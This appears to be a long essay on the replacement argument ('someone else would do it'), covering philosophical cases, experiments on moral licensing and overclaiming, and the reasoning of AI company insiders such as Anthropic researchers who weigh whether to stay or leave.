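Philosophers discussed the argument well before AI companies used it. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who counts only consequences would probably tell George to take the job. Williams thought this verdict came too easily, because it treats George's deepest commitments as just one more factor to weigh.

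In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover distinguished two claims that people easily confuse. One is that my contribution is too small to matter, and the other is that somebody else will do the thing if I don't.

Glover challenged the claim about small contributions by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. On their first raid, each bandit takes one villager's meal. By the next week they have scruples, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that when many small contributions add up to a harm, we should assign each person a share of it, even if nobody could perceive that share alone.

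The bean example doesn't answer the claim about replacements, because if another bandit is ready to replace each one who drops out, a bandit who refuses saves no beans. Glover accepted that the direct consequences may then be the same either way, and looked at side effects, such as the example that a refusal sets. He also considered the principle that a person should refuse to take part in evil whatever the results, which he named after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. He was wary of it because a person who follows it strictly will refuse even when other people suffer terribly as a result.

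In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither killer made a difference, because the man would have died anyway. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, so Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. This explains why "they would have done it without me" is not a complete defence. It is less useful to George, who wants to know what to do when he can't get the other chemist to refuse with him.

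In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan used probabilities to defend the view that only consequences matter. Suppose a weapons project slips by a month for every ten posts that stay empty, and an engineer doesn't know how many are empty now. Her refusal has a one in ten chance of causing a month's delay, so the average delay is about three days. Critics answer that organisations keep spare capacity, which can make the real chance much lower than one in ten. The calculation also no longer applies if a replacement fills her post the following week.

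### When the argument holds

The replacement argument is therefore partly a factual claim, and an insider can examine its parts. The official is right that her leaving would make things worse only if someone would replace her, and that person would be about as able as she is and behave worse. Her presence also must not make the whole effort larger.

Suppose her work does 10 units of harm a year. Her likely successor would do 90 per cent as much work but, being less scrupulous, would do 20 per cent more harm on each case. He would do 10 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 10.8 units of harm, so her staying would seem to reduce harm if the ministry were certain to fill the post. If there is only an 80 per cent chance that it does, the expected harm if she leaves is 0.8 × 10.8 = 8.64, which is less than the 10 she does herself. In the formula for the net effect of staying, *h* is then 10 − 8.64 = 1.36. She would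 need to change enough decisions to outweigh that, plus whatever credibility she lends the ministry. On these numbers, the replacement argument works by itself only if the chance of filling the post is above about 93 per cent.

The better an insider is at her job, the harder she is to replace and the more her work adds to the harm. Yet skilled people are often the ones who feel that they in particular must stay. An insider who believes her talent gives her unusual influence can't consistently treat her contribution to the harm as ordinary.

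She can also make the effort grow. A respected researcher attracts others who want to work with her, and some of them would otherwise have done something harmless. Even an ordinary applicant adds to the supply of people willing to do the work, and employers usually hire somewhat more people when that supply grows.

An insider who stays is most likely to deceive herself about how much worse her successor would be. She has never met him, so no evidence contradicts what she imagines. She could look at who applied last time, or at how colleagues with the same job and fewer doubts behave. If they handle their cases much as she does, she has little reason to expect him to be much worse.

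### Do people behave worse when someone else would do it?

Economists have tested something close to the replacement argument with real stakes. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants money to let a mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that the laboratory would have killed without the experiment. If a participant saved a mouse, the experimenters paid to keep it alive. Some participants decided alone whether to take ten euros or save a mouse. Others bargained as buyers and sellers over how to split a larger sum, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. More people accepted a mouse's death for ten euros or less when they bargained than when they decided alone.

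People often cite the study in discussions of "someone else would do it", but it fits them only loosely, because a seller who refused to trade did save that mouse. Its explanation is also disputed. When Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir repeated the work, people who made the individual choice over and over, without any market, became as willing to let mice die as people who traded. Repetition seemed to be responsible, which is closer to a gradual shift in personal limits than to reasoning that someone else would do it anyway.

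A later experiment by Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), is closer to the insider's position. Participants were in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member chose the money, so refusing saved the mice only if the other seven also refused. More people chose the money in these groups than when each decided the fate of a single mouse. Those who thought they were unlikely to affect the result were more willing to let the mice die.

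This isn't necessarily self-deception. Suppose each of the other members has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the money. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.6⁷, or about 3 per cent, so a participant who gives up the payment saves about 0.2 mice on average. If she were deciding alone, giving up the same payment would save one mouse. Someone who cares about mice but will only give up so much money to save them could sensibly refuse the payment when alone and accept it in the group. The link with beliefs is also ambiguous, since participants may have taken the money because they thought their choice didn't matter, or decided it didn't matter because they wanted the money.

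Bartling and Özdemir studied this excuse in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). They compared how people acted when another participant would take a selfish action if they declined it with how they acted when nobody else could. When people shared a norm that the action was immoral, having a replacement made no clear difference to what they did. Without such a norm, they were more likely to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise do so.

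If this finding holds outside the laboratory, the excuse is most attractive in new kinds of work, where people have not yet agreed on what is wrong. Hardly anyone would accept it from a concentration camp guard, but many people accept it from engineers. The finding also gives some support to Glover's point about side effects. An insider who refuses in public may not stop the project, but she can help create a norm that makes the excuse harder for the next person to use. However, an experiment with small payments can't measure how much one refusal would contribute.

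Studies of software engineers have found similar reasoning, mixed with a lack of power. David Gray Widder and colleagues interviewed people who worked on an open-source tool for making deepfakes. These developers believed that the technology was neutral and inevitable, and those beliefs were central to how they understood their responsibilities. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), Widder and Dawn Nafus found that AI engineers often saw possible harms as the responsibility of whoever handled the software before or after them. This is close to Bandura's displacement of responsibility, and modular software makes it easy because each engineer really does see only one part.

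But in *It's About Power* (2023), Widder and another group of co-authors reported that many engineers recognised the ethical problems in their work and felt unable to fix them. Some feared for their jobs or income, and others worked for firms that rewarded different priorities. An engineer who says "I can't change this" may therefore be describing her job accurately rather than deceiving herself, though that does not show that she should do the work.

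### Several companies, one race

The replacement argument causes the most trouble when several competitors use it at once. Suppose four companies are developing a dangerous technology, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if all continue. If one stops, its rivals hire its staff and take its customers, and the risk falls only to 19 per cent. If all four stop, it falls to 2 per cent.

Each company can then correctly say that stopping alone would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. Those reductions add up to four points, but the risk would fall by 18 points if they all stopped. A company that is more careful than its rivals may even be right to say that the risk would rise if it alone left. Each company is right about the effect of stopping alone, even though together they have created the race.

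A company's claim that it would change little by stopping is true only as long as the others continue. If three companies have stopped and the risk is down to 10 per cent, the last one can cut it by eight percentage points by stopping too. A company that makes this claim is therefore partly predicting what its rivals will do, and they are making the same prediction about it.

The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, describes the leading AI companies as caught in a "ridiculous prisoner's dilemma" in which Anthropic was founded to stop OpenAI from winning, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. This account leaves out their other motives, but Anthropic's founders did leave OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly.

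In a prisoner's dilemma, though, each side does better by continuing even if it knows the other will stop. That would be true of companies that mainly want profit, because the last one left would have the market to itself. But a company that mainly wants to avoid catastrophe should be glad to stop if it could be sure the others would too, which game theorists call an assurance problem. So a company that sincerely relies on the replacement argument ought to care a great deal about getting that assurance. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) draws much the same conclusion. Nate Soares, an AI-risk researcher who writes online as So8res, isn't sure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to "change the circumstances", and he doesn't think Anthropic has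 met it.

### The AI companies' case

Jeff Wu has heard the argument at two companies. He spent six years at OpenAI, working on keeping AI systems that are smarter than people under human control, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) recounts, in Chinese, an October 2026 interview with *New York Magazine* in which he compared the two companies' reasoning. Wu said that OpenAI talked more about the enormous benefits of AI and therefore had to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic talked more about the danger and so needed to see its competitors as evil. By this reasoning, if OpenAI and China were irresponsible, Anthropic had to push ahead.

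Only the reasoning Wu attributes to Anthropic is a replacement argument, since a company that expects huge benefits has a reason to build AI even with no rivals. Some other evidence supports his description. A *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in To Vima reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies in messages to colleagues. People inside Anthropic called its brand strategy the "healthy alternative". But a company may criticize its competitors because the criticism is true or because it wants their customers.

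The companies have a serious case. Governments have not stopped the development of more powerful AI, and no single company can. If the most cautious developer left, its researchers and customers would mostly go to others, and the people deciding how to test and release the most capable systems would on average be less worried about the dangers. Safety researchers need access to those systems because some dangers may appear only in the strongest ones. Legislators also listen to leading companies, and may not listen to a small institute. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) summarises a further argument from Amodei, the "race to the top", in which the leading developers' safety methods eventually spread to the rest. If the companies ever negotiate a joint slowdown, a company that has already dropped out will have nothing to offer.

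Rivals sometimes step in quickly. When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over the military use of its models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a deal with the Pentagon the same week, according to Frontier Voices. That is good evidence that a replacement existed. It is less clear that the result was worse, because the Pentagon reportedly gave OpenAI terms it had refused Anthropic.

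The most detailed criticism from a former employee accepts much of this case. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team that built tools for its researchers, and left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits the company with valuable safety research, work on regulation and real sacrifices. But he was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

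His main objection is that Anthropic sped up the AI race as a whole, by advancing the most capable models itself and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He thinks it also helped Chinese developers, who could train their own systems on its models' outputs (distillation). By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, later planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually considered it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. If he is right, comparing Anthropic with a worse company in its place is incomplete, because the race might have been slower without Anthropic, though it is hard to say by how much.

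Zarkesh also explains how the argument can distort a company's view of its rivals. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by saying that it can't trust them to lead. Thinking better of them would weaken that justification, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. He felt the same pull, and writes that "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". He says he didn't recognise the full extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left.

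This describes well how a wish could influence the replacement argument, but people can be untrustworthy even when others have a motive to distrust them. IT之家 quotes Zarkesh as accepting that Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI has historical reasons. His main example of OpenAI's good faith is its decision to publish figures on how fast its underlying models are improving, which could help the companies agree on a pace. He calls it an olive branch, though he admits OpenAI may favour a pace set by that measure because it would help OpenAI compete.

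Anthropic has also done things that are hard to explain if the argument is only an excuse. By the start of December 2026, it had delayed its next major training run, moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. These steps set it back in the race and weaken the claim that slowing down alone is pointless, although Anthropic could reply that a short delay keeps its position and a full stop would give it up. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks a company can be the best one available and still not be good enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the verdict depends largely on how hard one thinks the safety problems are. If no company working at this speed can solve them, having the most careful company in front may not help much.

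People who share these worries make opposite choices about working there. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining the company to help design its AI model's character. According to PBS NewsHour, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after concluding that competition made it impossible for any company to do this safely.

An employee can't justify staying just by arguing that a less careful company would lead if Anthropic stopped, because that doesn't show who would replace her if she left. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people, so her successor there would quite likely share her concerns, and the claim that someone worse would do her job is weak. The claim is stronger for a worried employee at a company that hires few people like her, though she may also have less support there when she objects.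 In either case, if she is one of the few people who can do the work, her leaving might slow the company down.

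## Do good deeds make later compromises easier to accept?

An insider who excuses her work with the replacement argument, by pointing to what someone else would do in her job, may also point to the good she has already done. Moral licensing is the proposed effect by which a good deed makes a later bad one feel more acceptable. Suppose the trade official persuades the minister to refuse a shipment of missiles in March. When a doubtful sale of armoured vehicles reaches her desk in June, she signs it with less reluctance than she would have felt in February.

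The evidence that good deeds make later compromises easier to accept looks much weaker than it did ten years ago. If the effect is real, it would be awkward for insiders, because each success that justified staying would also make the next compromise easier.

### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have proposed two ways licensing might work. In the first, good deeds offset later bad ones. The official still thinks the vehicle sale is wrong, but feels that what she did in March entitles her to approve it. In the second, her good deeds are credentials that change how the sale looks. She fought the missile shipment, which suggests that she cares about civilians, so it seems she must have a decent reason for approving the vehicles. Credentials should therefore work best when an act is ambiguous, since a good record can't make an obvious crime look innocent.

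An official who spends credits may see clearly what she is doing, but one who relies on credentials is at greater risk of self-deception, because her record is no evidence of where the vehicles will go. She may also misjudge the record itself. Daniel Effron reported in 2014 that people overestimate their moral credentials when they feel under threat, so an insider whose friends have been criticising her job might exaggerate the importance of a very small victory.

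Benoît Monin and Dale Miller began this line of research in 2001 with three experiments on prejudice. In the first, people who had been given a chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were afterwards more willing to say that a stereotypically male job suited a man better. In the second, an imaginary recruitment task that Chambers (2023) describes in *Revisiting moral licensing*, participants who could first pick a candidate from a disadvantaged group were more willing to prefer a white man for a second job than those who could not. In the third, people who had first had a chance to appear unprejudiced spoke more freely, even to an audience that didn't know about it.

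Ethan Meyers, who reviewed a plan to repeat the second experiment, objected that the original had not tested the credentials explanation. It measured whether people became more willing to state a preference, but not whether they came to see that preference as less prejudiced.

### What happened when psychologists repeated the experiments

Early evidence that good deeds lead to worse behaviour afterwards looked solid. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015), Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who did a good deed will behave worse than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

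Published studies had larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals were turning down weak results. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this in two ways, using 76 effects from a later meta-analysis. (They also found that it had entered one effect of about 0.5 twice, as 3.2 and 3.5, because the original article had mislabelled its standard errors.)

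Kuper and Bott's first method relies on the fact that small studies reach significance only if they find large effects. If small studies report larger effects than big ones, one can extend the trend to an imaginary study with no sampling error. This gave an effect of −0.05. The second method estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published and adjusts for that, which gave 0.18. The first method can correct too much, and the second probably corrected too little here because researchers in this field sometimes count results that just miss significance as successes. When Kuper and Bott allowed for this in an unplanned analysis, the second estimate fell to about 0.05.

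Large replications have mostly found small effects or none. Many Labs 3 repeated one of Monin and Miller's experiments with 3,134 people and found an effect of 0.15, about half the earlier average. It did not reproduce a difference between men and women in the original data, but *Be careful what you wish for* (2016), a reply from the original researchers' side, pointed out that their theory had never predicted one. Blanken and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, failed three times to reproduce a well-known finding that people who write about their own good traits then give less to charity. Their last attempt had 940 people. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's recruitment experiment, and FORRT's atlas of replications records the result as a failure in its entry *Moral credentials and the expression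 of prejudice*.

In the broadest test, *Moral Licensing* by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), 22 doctoral students each reran a randomly chosen licensing study online with two and a half times as many participants as the original. Licensing appeared in 73 per cent of findings in the original studies but only 8 per cent in the replications, where 72 per cent showed no effect. The original samples were so small that the typical study had only a 59 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it reported.

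### Does it matter who is watching?

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) offer a possible defence of the older studies in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*. They suggest that licensing depends on reputation, so it disappears when people take part alone at a computer. On their account, someone who has shown an observer that she is decent can then behave slightly less well without losing the observer's good opinion.

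They sorted experiments by whether anyone could see what participants did. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when someone watched directly and −0.01 when nobody did. An effect of 0.51 would mean that someone who had done a good deed would behave worse than someone who hadn't about 64 per cent of the time. But this estimate comes from only 11 results and 546 people, and plausible values range from zero to 0.79. The experiments had about 50 people each, and small studies like these are the ones that exaggerated the effect. The evidence for an effect also vanished in one of six checks that used different starting assumptions.

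The reputation theory also fits badly with Monin and Miller's third experiment, where the audience didn't know about the good deed, though Kuper and Bott list only 21 participants in that experiment.

Current evidence suggests that a good deed nobody sees makes people behave worse afterwards by between 0 and 0.15 standard deviations, probably closer to 0. If someone is watching, the effect may be about half a standard deviation, but one large experiment could easily overturn that figure.

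Insiders do most of their work in front of colleagues, so the uncertain figure is the one that matters to them. It is hard to apply because the observers in nearly all of these experiments were strangers, while an insider's colleagues may have watched her for ten years. One study did find licensing among friends. Rotella and colleagues also doubt that people automatically think about their own virtue after a good deed. If they are right, licensing may have less to do with self-deception than psychologists assumed. For example, an official known for her scruples who lets a doubtful sale through may be judging correctly that her colleagues will forgive her.

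Her reputation can still do harm by lending the ministry credibility, and her colleagues may also use her good record to excuse their own compromises. Maryam Kouchaki reported in 2011 that people can feel licensed by others' good deeds. If that finding holds up, a domesticated dissenter such as George Ball may have made his colleagues more comfortable with a decision by arguing against it. But the finding belongs to the same early literature and deserves the same caution.

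### When people stay consistent instead

A good deed can also lead to more good deeds. In the audit by Donnelly and colleagues, five of the 25 replicated findings showed this kind of consistency, more than twice as many as showed licensing. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such finding.

Psychologists have several ideas about why a good deed sometimes makes people feel freer to behave badly (licensing) and sometimes leads them to keep behaving well (consistency). Cost may matter, since one team found licensing after good deeds that were free and consistency after expensive ones. Paul Conway and Johanna Peetz found licensing when people recalled a recent or concrete act, and consistency when they thought about the distant past or their traits. In another study, people who saw a good deed as progress towards a goal eased off, while those who saw it as a sign of commitment carried on.

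If these findings are right, an official is most at risk of accepting a compromise just after an easy win that she counts as progress, while one who has given up a promotion on principle should find the next refusal easier. But Donnelly and colleagues say researchers still don't understand the question well, and the findings come from the same kind of study that has replicated badly.

The type of later behaviour may also matter. Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 217 effects from 31,242 people and found reliable licensing in studies that measured whether people did something bad, but not in studies that measured whether they did less good. The audit fits this pattern. Its five consistent findings concerned charity and the environment, while its only clear case of licensing concerned dishonesty. In that case, people who had earned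 money through a platform with a social purpose declared less of it as taxable income. This is one experiment, but their situation closely resembles that of someone paid by an organisation with an admirable mission. However, Štěpán Bahník and Marek Vranka (2022) found no licensing in a laboratory task about taking bribes.

### Good deeds that haven't happened yet

People may also treat good deeds they only plan to do as a license to behave badly. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Cojoc and Stoian, in which people cheated more when they expected to give to charity afterwards. Rotella and colleagues found an average effect of 0.53 in experiments where participants stated a good intention, compared with 0.26 for good deeds people had already done. However, the 0.53 estimate comes from five results and 553 people, with no correction for publication bias, and the differences between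 types of good deed could be due to chance.

A planned good deed would be an especially convenient licence, because it requires no sacrifice yet and can excuse one compromise after another until the time comes to carry it out. An AI researcher who has pledged to give away most of her shares could use that pledge to justify compromises every working day until she sells the shares.

According to 不懂经, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, calls a similar pattern in companies "moral debt". He had repeatedly heard people at AI companies argue that they should first gather a lot of power and credibility and then use it for good, for example by winning better regulation or making AI safer. But they gather that power by building technology they themselves consider dangerous. The essay adds that companies can always put off repaying the debt as long as competitors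 keep moving. This is much like the effectiveness trap, with a whole company saving up its influence.

"Debt" is a better word for this than "licence" because a debtor knows that she still owes something. It also allows that the borrowing may have been sensible. The experiments do not show that companies behave like students who cheat for small sums. The important questions are how large the debt has grown and how likely the company is to repay it.

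Suppose each year of racing adds 2 units of expected harm, and the company promises to do 15 units of good once it is powerful enough. After five years the harm totals 10 units, so the plan is worthwhile only if the chance that the company keeps its promise is above two thirds. After eight years the harm totals 16 units, and even a promise certain to be kept wouldn't make up for it. A company that intends to keep its promise should therefore be able to say roughly when it will start and what it will do. It can also do some of the good early. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to delay a training run and move researchers to safety work looks like an example, although outsiders can't easily tell how much of the harm it offsets.

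### Licensing and bargaining

An insider who gives way on one issue to win another may simply be making a good trade. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the minister refuses a licence for the vehicles if the official objects, and a 6 per cent chance if she doesn't. She offers to drop her objection if he will refuse a sale of drones. Dropping it lowers the chance that he refuses the vehicle licence by 4 percentage points. If the deal raises the chance that he refuses the drones from 10 to 50 per cent, she should take it, provided the two sales are about equally harmful.

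She should also ask why the minister would agree. He gains little when she drops an objection he can nearly always overrule, unless it would cause delays or might reach the newspapers. If the deal seems too good, he may have been planning to refuse the drones anyway, and then she has conceded the vehicles for nothing.

A note written on the day of the deal would help to show whether the official made a trade. The note should record what she conceded, what the minister promised in return and by when, and what he would probably have done otherwise. Clare Short could have written most of that note in March 2003, because Tony Blair had made her definite promises. If the official can describe her gain only as goodwill, or first thought of it after signing, she probably didn't make a trade.

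If moral licensing were at work, the official would approve more doubtful cases after a victory, including cases unrelated to any deal. But she might also do this because she reasonably thought she had used up the minister's patience and should choose her next fight carefully. A better test is whether a win also makes her more lenient with small licences that she decides alone and the minister never sees. Neither bargaining nor tact could explain that. The test would miss any moral licensing that happens only in front of other people.

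She would also need many cases. If she compared 50 licences decided after a win with 50 decided at other times, a rise in approvals from 40 to 60 per cent would barely be distinguishable from chance. A study needs about 700 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, so she has little hope of finding one that small in her own files. To check whether the minister kept his side of a bargain, she needs only the note and his decision on the drones.

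## Do insiders overrate their own influence?

Even an official who keeps careful notes of her bargains has to judge how much she contributed to softening a decision. Psychologists have found that people who share work with others tend to overestimate their own contribution, and that people think better of a product they helped to supervise. They have also found that people can underestimate their influence. When people ask for a favour in person, they usually expect more refusals than they get.

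### Claims that add up to more than 100 per cent

If a minister softens an export decision after six advisers object, and each adviser privately claims 30 per cent of the credit, their claims add up to 180 per cent. Any one of them may deserve 30 per cent or more, but they can't all be right.

Psychologists call it overclaiming when people overestimate their own share of a joint effort. Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly studied it in 1979 by asking married couples how much each spouse did around the house. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) reports that the two spouses' claims added up to 103 per cent on average, only slightly more than the possible total. But spouses also claimed too large a part in starting arguments and making a mess, which a wish to look good can't explain. They seem to have noticed and remembered their own actions better than their partner's. Schroeder told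 Medical Xpress (2016) that people who overclaim "think their reporting is accurate".

If inattention is the cause, overclaiming should grow with group size, because there are more people to overlook. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley tested this in four studies in *Many hands make overlooked work* (2016). The table gives the total credit claimed in three of those studies, as a percentage of the work.

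| Who made the claims | Smaller groups | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of journal articles (three or six per article) | 205 | 261 |
| Teams in a handgrip contest (three or six members) | 104 | 114 |
| People remembering groups they had belonged to | 141 | 171 |

The handgrip contest provides the best evidence, although its totals were the smallest. The researchers randomly assigned 339 visitors to a Chicago science museum to teams, and each visitor squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as often as possible in a minute. In six-person teams, members who thought only about their own share made claims that added up to 123 per cent, or about 20 per cent each, when the true average was 17. The authors' totals are less reliable because the researchers projected them from the claims of first authors, who usually do the most work. The third study is also less reliable because people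 may have remembered groups in which they had done a lot.

In the fourth study, MBA students in study groups of eight or more claimed shares of the group's work that added up to over 140 per cent. They claimed less if they had first written down the other members' names, even if they didn't estimate what the others had done.

Advisers may be especially prone to overstating their contribution, because they influence a decision without making it. Schroeder describes an experiment in which three people who did a job together claimed shares that added up to about 110 per cent, while the shares claimed by two people and their manager added up to 120 per cent.

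The same inattention can also make people claim too little. *On the genesis of inflated (and deflated) judgments of responsibility* reports three studies in which people judged their share of joint work mainly by how much they had done themselves, so they could underestimate their share when nobody had done much. For example, an official who has written only two critical memos might underestimate her share of her ministry's internal criticism because she forgets that her colleagues have written none.

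### Credit and making a difference

An insider's counterfactual influence is the difference her presence made, which can be smaller or larger than her fair share of the credit. Suppose the minister would have softened the export decision if at least four of his six advisers had objected. All six did, so he would have softened it even if one of them had not, and each adviser's counterfactual influence was zero. If he would have softened it only if all six had objected, each adviser can truthfully say that it wouldn't have happened without her. Each adviser's fair share of the credit is about 17 per cent in both cases.

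The experiments on overclaiming therefore don't directly show that insiders overrate the difference they make. But an adviser who remembers her own objection vividly and the other five dimly will tend to think the result depended on her, which is usually less likely the more allies she had.

Ross and Sicoly's study of couples also suggests a way to tell inattention from self-deception. An insider who only overlooks her colleagues' work should exaggerate her part in bad decisions as well as good ones. If she put the same work into a softened decision and a harsh one, but claims 30 per cent of the responsibility for the first and 2 per cent for the second, wishful thinking is probably affecting her estimates.

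### Why supervised work looks better

An insider may also overrate the result itself because she helped produce it. In *Faith in Supervision and the Self-Enhancement Bias*, Pfeffer, Cialdini and colleagues (1998) asked people to judge identical work that a supervisor had supposedly controlled to varying degrees. Buell (1997) reports that the 282 MBA students in the experiment believed some of them would manage others in designing a wristwatch advertisement, when in fact all of them played managers. The more involved and in control they felt, the better they rated the advertisement, their subordinate and their own management.

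Observers with no part in the work also rated the advertisement higher when they thought a supervisor had controlled it more closely. Vanity can't explain their ratings, so some of the effect must come from a general faith in supervision. Both effects shrank when the researchers used the terms "team leader" and "team member" instead of "supervisor" and "subordinate".

*The potential pay off from applied psychology* (2005) cites the experiment as showing that people think better of decisions they helped to make. That stretches a result about a watch advertisement, but something similar very likely happens in ministries. An official who has commented on three drafts of an arms policy will probably like the final version better than if she had first read it in a newspaper. She can easily mistake that difference for an improvement she brought about, especially if the improvement she sees is a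 better tone or a more thoughtful approach. She is less likely to make this mistake about something concrete, such as whether the policy still allows the missiles.

### Being heard after the decision

A 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley comes closest to the position of a domesticated dissenter. Students worked on a task with a production goal set by the experimenter. Some could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, and some never. Those who spoke beforehand felt most fairly treated, but those who spoke after the decision still felt more fairly treated than those who had no say.

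The students who spoke too late were not necessarily confused, because a hearing shows respect, and people can reasonably value respect even when it changes nothing. Insiders go wrong when they infer from fair treatment that they made a difference.

Insiders can easily mistake being heard for having influence. For example, an official objects to a sale, and the minister asks good questions and writes down her answers. She rightly feels that he took her seriously. A month later he approves the sale with a shorter delivery schedule and an extra reporting requirement. Most decisions change in some detail between the first draft and the signature, but she remembers the meeting and connects the changes to it. If nothing changes, she may treat an invitation to the next meeting as a result, much as George Ball made access to meetings his test for staying.

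In a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, *Action or opportunity* found that having an opportunity to speak predicted how fairly participants thought they were treated, while actually speaking did not. An official who is saving her influence for later might therefore be reassured by opportunities to speak that she never uses.

These tasks were brief, with little at stake, and they mainly measured fairness rather than influence. People may feel good after one polite hearing but not after fifty, though Ball's good feeling lasted for at least a year or two.

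### The illusion of control

People sometimes act as if they could influence events that depend entirely on chance. The psychologist Ellen Langer named this the illusion of control in 1975. *Illusion of control* describes one of her experiments, in which people bet on drawing a higher card than an opponent who was secretly working for her. They bet almost 50 per cent more when he seemed unsure of himself, though his manner had no effect on the cards.

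In one experiment, people who had picked their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that these people might have expected to regret selling the ticket without thinking it was more likely to win. The paper also lists several failures to repeat such results. *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, a meta-analysis, put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large. However, *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, by Monson, James and colleagues, mentions more recent gambling experiments that found no effect.

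A related result has held up better. Langer and Jane Roth had people predict coin tosses, and those who happened to win early thought they were better at predicting. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance* records a successful 2022 replication with a smaller effect. An official whose first two objections happen to succeed may similarly overestimate her influence, and correct that estimate only slowly over the next twenty failures.

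The more serious criticism is that these experiments tested people who had no control over the outcome. Such people can only estimate their control correctly or too high, so any error will look like an illusion of control. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore also tested people who did have control. In one experiment, participants had a good deal of control over a timer that kept turning their screens black, but thought they had much less. Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, concludes that people have imperfect information about their control, and so overestimate it when it is low and underestimate it when it is high.

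This paper warrants some caution because Francesca Gino has since been accused of falsifying data in other work, which she denies, and her co-author Don Moore writes in Many Co-Authors' *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control* that she handled all the data files for this one. He adds that a direct replication largely confirmed the second study. Moore and Healy (2008) also support the general idea in *The trouble with overconfidence*, where they report that people overestimate how well they did on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones.

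An insider can overrate or underrate her influence without any wishful thinking. Suppose she has a general expectation that she will change 30 per cent of the decisions she objects to, and her estimate of her influence always falls halfway between that figure and the truth. She will then estimate 17 per cent if she really changes 4 per cent, and 50 per cent if she really changes 70 per cent.

Most insiders are probably closer to 4 per cent than to 70 on the matters they care about most, because they are objecting to something their superiors want. If so, they would probably overrate their influence even if they were honest with themselves. Motivated reasoning could raise their estimates further, but it isn't needed to explain the overestimate.

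### People who ask get more than they expect

The strongest contrary evidence, from Vanessa Bohns and her colleagues, suggests that people underestimate their influence. Bohns (2016), in *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others*, reviews studies in which participants predicted how many strangers would agree to a request and then made it. They asked more than 14,000 people for favours such as lending a phone or filling in a short questionnaire. On average, they underestimated how often people would agree by 48 per cent.

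Participants underestimated how often others would agree to their requests because they failed to appreciate how awkward it is to say no. The error also appears with bad requests. *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work* (Bohns and Flynn, 2013) describes a study in which participants asked strangers to vandalise a library book. Many of the strangers protested and then did it anyway, and far more agreed than the participants had predicted.

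People can also fail to see influence they have already had. In a 1986 experiment, interviewers asked someone political questions and pressed a button that told the person whether to read out a liberal or a conservative answer. Interviewers who had called for mostly liberal answers still rated the person as more liberal.

Bohns and Flynn argue that employees underrate their influence at work, including over their bosses, and keep quiet about wrongdoing because they expect nobody to listen. In *Illusions of Control*, on the Learn Moore blog, Moore similarly says that many people feel powerless to change the organisations they work in. If they are right, some of the officials who sat silently through the Vietnam meetings had more influence than they thought and did not use it.

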